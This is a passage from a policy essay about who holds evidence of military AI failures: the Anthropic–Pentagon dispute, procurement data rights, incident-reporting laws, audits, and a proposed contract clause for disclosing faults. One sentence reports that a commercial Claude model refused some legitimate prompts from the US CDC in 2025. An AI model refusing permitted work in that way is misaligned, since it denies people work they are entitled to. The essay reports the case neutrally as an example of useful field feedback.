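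Who holds the records of use depends on how the supplier delivers the system. Goussac and Boulanin describe "AI as a service", in which the supplier keeps updating the product, usually through a cloud platform. The supplier may then see problems across all its customers, while the buyer never has a finished version to test. If the system runs on a closed military network, the supplier may be unable to see how it is used.

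### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A lawsuit has revealed details of one arrangement between an AI company and the United States government. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In late February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and in March the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply chain risk.

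According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not change the model it supplied, shut it down or read the Pentagon's prompts once it was in place. The government version of Claude scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. The Pentagon and cloud providers tested each new model without Anthropic's supervision before approving it.

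This arrangement protects military secrets, but the developer learns of a failure in the field only if someone reports it. Such reports can be useful. When a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, Anthropic learned of the problem and worked with the government and its partners on a solution.

Terms of use can also reflect what a company knows about the risks of its system. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company's proposed limits came from its understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". The company did not think Claude could carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and it also objected on principle. The Pentagon saw the limits as an attempt to gain a veto over military operations. A usage limit is a poor warning because the buyer cannot learn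 from it how often the system fails, or whether the seller would object even if it never failed. Test results would let the buyer check the technical claim separately from the moral one.

Two courts have ruled on the dispute under different laws. In August 2026 the California court held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. It found that the company had no backdoor into deployed models, and noted the government's concession that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a broader 2018 law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority accepted that the company had noble intentions but considered them irrelevant under that law. The majority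 reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October. Morse thinks the full court will probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

The courts' findings about access are compatible, because a supplier may have no control over the version in service but a great deal over the next one. Even a buyer that has tested one version thoroughly will therefore know less than its supplier again with each new release, unless the contract provides for new evidence.

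The case may also discourage suppliers from asking how armies use their products. One of the Pentagon's stated reasons was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Media reports in the court record identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to this use. The Pentagon feared that the supplier might withdraw its software during a conflict, a worry that many foreign buyers share. But developers cannot find faults without asking how their products performed. A contract could remove much of the doubt about whether suppliers may ask such questions by naming an officer to receive them.

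In 2025, Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft said it had not looked at the customer's content and had relied on its own business records, which included the use of storage in the Netherlands. The company could see how much data the unit was storing, but it learned from journalists what that data might be.

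### Why the knowledge stays with companies

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A record of faults can qualify, and so can a list of failed training runs, since a competitor could use it to avoid the same mistakes. An American official who discloses a contractor's trade secret without legal authority commits a crime, so a cautious official will not share such records.

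Contracts also limit what a government may do with the information it receives. Under American defence procurement rules, the limits depend largely on who paid for the development. If the government paid for all of it, it can generally share the technical data with anyone, subject to secrecy and export rules. If the company paid, the government can use the data but can seldom disclose them outside government. If both paid, the government can usually share the data for its own purposes, including cooperation with foreign forces. Commercial software normally comes with the company's standard licence.

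Products developed for the military are an exception. If the contract orders a test as part of the work, the government gets unlimited rights to the results, even if the company paid to develop the product. A ministry can thus secure evidence by ordering new trials in the contract instead of asking for the results of old ones. Leaving such rights out of the original contract is expensive. In 2023 the US Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, blamed "acquisition malpractice" for the government's lack of technical data on the F-35 fighter, which left it dependent on the manufacturer for maintenance.

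Confidentiality terms may even cover results that the customer produced. Some software licences forbid users to publish performance tests without the seller's permission. Programmers call this a DeWitt clause, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose tests in the early 1980s made Oracle's database look slow. If a licence for a recognizer contained such a clause, an army that measured its failure rate in snow could still need the company's consent to tell an ally.

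Companies also fear that their own records will be used against them in court. General Motors trained engineers to avoid words such as "defect" in their reports, as American regulators revealed in 2014 when they penalized the company for reporting a deadly ignition fault years late. American law gives makers of military equipment some reason to be candid. A 1988 Supreme Court decision protects a manufacturer from many lawsuits over a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the manufacturer warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not. But a company that never looked for faults has nothing to report, and the decision gives manufacturers no reason to warn foreign buyers.

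The possible loss of sales can also give a company a reason to withhold evidence. Boeing had agreed to give one airline a $1 million discount on each 737 MAX if regulators required pilots to train in a simulator. It therefore had a financial interest in how much regulators learned about the aircraft's new flight-control software. Boeing admitted in 2021 that employees had misled the American regulator about that software, which had contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

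A buyer with only one possible supplier has little power to insist on getting trial records. The Pentagon said it had many other vendors, yet it allowed up to 180 days to remove Claude from its systems. A small army that has trained all its operators on one product would probably need much longer. Fast procurement weakens the buyer's position further. Goussac and Boulanin report that companies have pressed governments to buy faster, and that Palantir and Anduril told a British parliamentary committee that AI firms measure product timelines in weeks or months. A ministry buying on that schedule has little time to read trial records, even if it gets them.

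### The companies' case

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some of this evidence to themselves. A manufacturer that has paid for 3,000 winter trials has a list of the hardest cases, which would help a competitor build a better recognizer at little cost. If buyers could pass the full records to that competitor, the next manufacturer might run fewer trials. Each ministry that stores the records is also another place spies could steal them from. A company that discloses a fault may also lose a sale to one that keeps quiet about the same fault.

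American pesticide law offers a partial answer. A manufacturer can often rely on a competitor's safety studies if it pays compensation, and arbitrators set the amount if the two disagree. The public can obtain many of the studies, but the government may not simply give them to multinational pesticide producers. States could similarly let every user of a recognizer see its trial results, but require competitors to pay to build on them.

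The argument about investment has a limit, though, because a company that is free to hide bad results also has less reason to look for them. A duty to disclose works best alongside a duty to test, since otherwise a company can have fewer bad results to report by running fewer trials.

### Reporting laws

Laws that require AI companies to report incidents barely cover military use, so they do little to remove the need for bargaining. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems that companies sell or armies use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". A system sold for both civilian and military purposes remains covered for its civilian use. The Act also requires developers of the most powerful general models to report serious incidents. The exemption mentions AI systems but not models, so it is unclear whether a developer would have to report a death that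 its model, built into a weapon, helped to cause.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has no general exemption for military customers. It requires developers of frontier models, meaning those trained with the most computing power, to report critical safety incidents to a state office, normally within 15 days. But apart from certain cases of theft, loss of control and deception by a model, an incident counts only if it involves harm from a catastrophic risk, such as a model killing more than 50 people without meaningful human oversight. The law excludes risks from lawful federal government activity. If a frontier model had recommended the school in Minab as a target and a person had approved the strike, the developer would probably not have had to report it, even though the number of deaths was above the threshold. A small vision model that mistakes tractors for artillery would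 not count as a frontier model.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, shortens the deadline to 72 hours. Its final text closely follows California's, so it probably leaves the same gap. Neither state's law requires anyone to notify a foreign army that uses the same model.

A better precedent is a 2019 American procurement rule that required many contractors to report seriously defective common parts to a database shared by government and industry, within 60 days of discovering the defect. A company that had used the same bolt or chip in another weapon could then check its own stock. A widely used vision model is similar to such a part, because one fault may appear in a dozen products. However, the rule exempted most commercial products, a category that includes much of the AI software companies sell. A version for military AI would have to cover commercial products, and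 allies would need access to the database.

### Audits and voluntary codes

An outside auditor can examine a company's secrets and tell buyers only what they need to know, which guards against theft better than sending the records to every customer. But an auditor whom the company chooses and pays may want to please it. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in Gujarat, India, in an experiment published in 2013. Some factories kept hiring their own pollution auditors. For others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limits, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. Buyers of military AI could likewise pay into a common fund and have its managers choose the auditor.

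Voluntary codes require less of companies and can cover firms in many countries. UNIDIR launched work on one with the UN human rights office at the A Coruña summit in February 2026 (UNIDIR, 2026). Its *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* will consist of principles and practical guidelines, which companies, governments and campaigners are still drafting. The named contributors are Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation, and others have chosen to stay anonymous. Contributing does not commit a company to anything. ABC News reported that in October UNIDIR planned further consultations with defence technology firms, software developers, subcontractors and investors.

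Involving the companies makes sense because they know which requirements they could meet. But they have an interest in vague wording, and anonymity makes it harder to judge who influenced the text. A useful test of the finished framework will be whether companies are asked to tell all their customers about a dangerous fault or only to be "transparent".

A voluntary code can gain force if governments refuse to buy from companies that ignore it. This happened with a code of conduct that many private security firms signed in 2010. The US State Department later required firms to be members of the code's oversight body to bid on its main contract for guarding diplomats, and Switzerland legally required firms that provide security services abroad to adhere to the code.

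SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, will recommend how states can turn their legal commitments into standards and guidance for industry. As part of this project, it held a closed meeting on 9 and 10 September 2026 with defence and foreign ministries, companies, academics and bodies such as the ICRC and NATO. Participants compared how far they consider the law of war in their dealings with each other during design and procurement (SIPRI, 2026). A closed meeting may encourage companies to speak about failures, but a buyer who did not attend learns nothing until SIPRI publishes the recommendations.

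### A clause for the contract

A buyer does not have to wait for a law or a code. A workable contract clause could provide that:

- the seller supplies the complete results of its trials of the delivered version, including failures, and says where and when it collected the training data;
- it does the same for each new version before the buyer installs it;
- it tells the buyer within 72 hours if it learns of a fault that could kill or injure someone, even if another customer found the fault;
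- the buyer owns the results of its own trials and the records of its own use, and reports dangerous faults to the seller where secrecy allows;
- the buyer may tell other users and its own oversight bodies how the system fails, how often, in what conditions, and what limits the harm;
- it may publish such findings after a fix or after 90 days, whichever comes first, and may warn people in immediate danger at any time;
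- it may not pass on source code, training data or the model itself;
- the seller obtains matching promises from its own suppliers.

A seller will probably object that competitors would use the published failure rates against it. They would, so the clause is fairer if several buyers demand it from every seller, for instance in their published requirements for suppliers. The seller may also point out that a finding published by one buyer could endanger another whose drones still have the fault. This is a good objection, so the buyer should have to consult the other users before publishing, and extend the 90 days if they need more time to install the fix.

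Sellers who object that 72 hours is too short to confirm a fault can say in the first notice that the cause is unknown, for example when a drone strays across a border. Secrecy is a harder problem, because the seller may have promised an earlier customer to keep its findings secret, or that customer may have classified them, and the new clause cannot override either restriction. The seller can describe the fault without naming the customer or the place, and if even that would break the law, it should ask the customer's government for permission. A small integrator that cannot get promises from a large model developer should tell the buyer which records it could not obtain, so that the buyer can test more or restrict the system's use.

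The clause will work only if the penalty for hiding a fault is large enough. Suppose disclosure would cost the seller $20 million in repairs and lost sales, and there is a 25% chance that the buyer will discover the fault anyway. A seller that cares only about money will disclose the fault only if the penalty for hiding it exceeds $80 million, since 25% of $80 million is $20 million. Few sellers would accept such a penalty on a $50 million contract. Now suppose that five armies use the system, each has an independent 25% chance of finding the fault, and the clause lets them tell one another. The chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76%, so a penalty of about $26 million is enough. The right to share findings therefore also makes the seller more likely to report faults. The contract can also make disclosure less expensive for the seller by stating that a fault report is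 not an admission of liability.

### Whether companies have a duty of their own

Bruun and Goussac stress that the law of war applies primarily to states. They find almost no mention of that law on the websites and recruitment pages of companies such as Palantir, Anduril and Anthropic. They warn governments against relying on suppliers to make a system lawful.

People who run companies can commit war crimes. In 1946 a British military court sentenced two German businessmen to death for supplying poison gas that they knew the SS was using to kill prisoners. But such cases concern people who knowingly helped with atrocities, and a manager who keeps quiet about a recognition system's errors at dusk would rarely meet that standard. The UN's 2011 Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights are broader. Under them, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights whatever governments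 do, and should disclose how they deal with serious risks to people. The principles are not legally binding, and they allow commercial confidentiality to limit disclosure.

The moral case is stronger, because the argument from imposed risk applies as much to a company that sells a targeting system as to a state that sells one, even if no government has asked for a warning. In many countries, a manufacturer of cars or heaters has a legal duty to warn customers about dangers it discovers after the sale, and such a warning is no less important for a weapon.

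A company has less freedom than a state to decide whom to tell. If it published a fault in a system that an army was using, it could break secrecy laws and expose soldiers to attack. It should normally tell its customers first, including the foreign ones, and leave wider warnings to their governments. If a customer ignores the warning and keeps using the system in conditions where it mistakes civilians for soldiers, the company should stop supporting that use and report the fault to an inspector or parliamentary committee authorised to receive secrets. Governments that want to hear about such faults will first have to give companies the right to report them, because few suppliers will risk their largest contract in the hope that someone will protect them afterwards.
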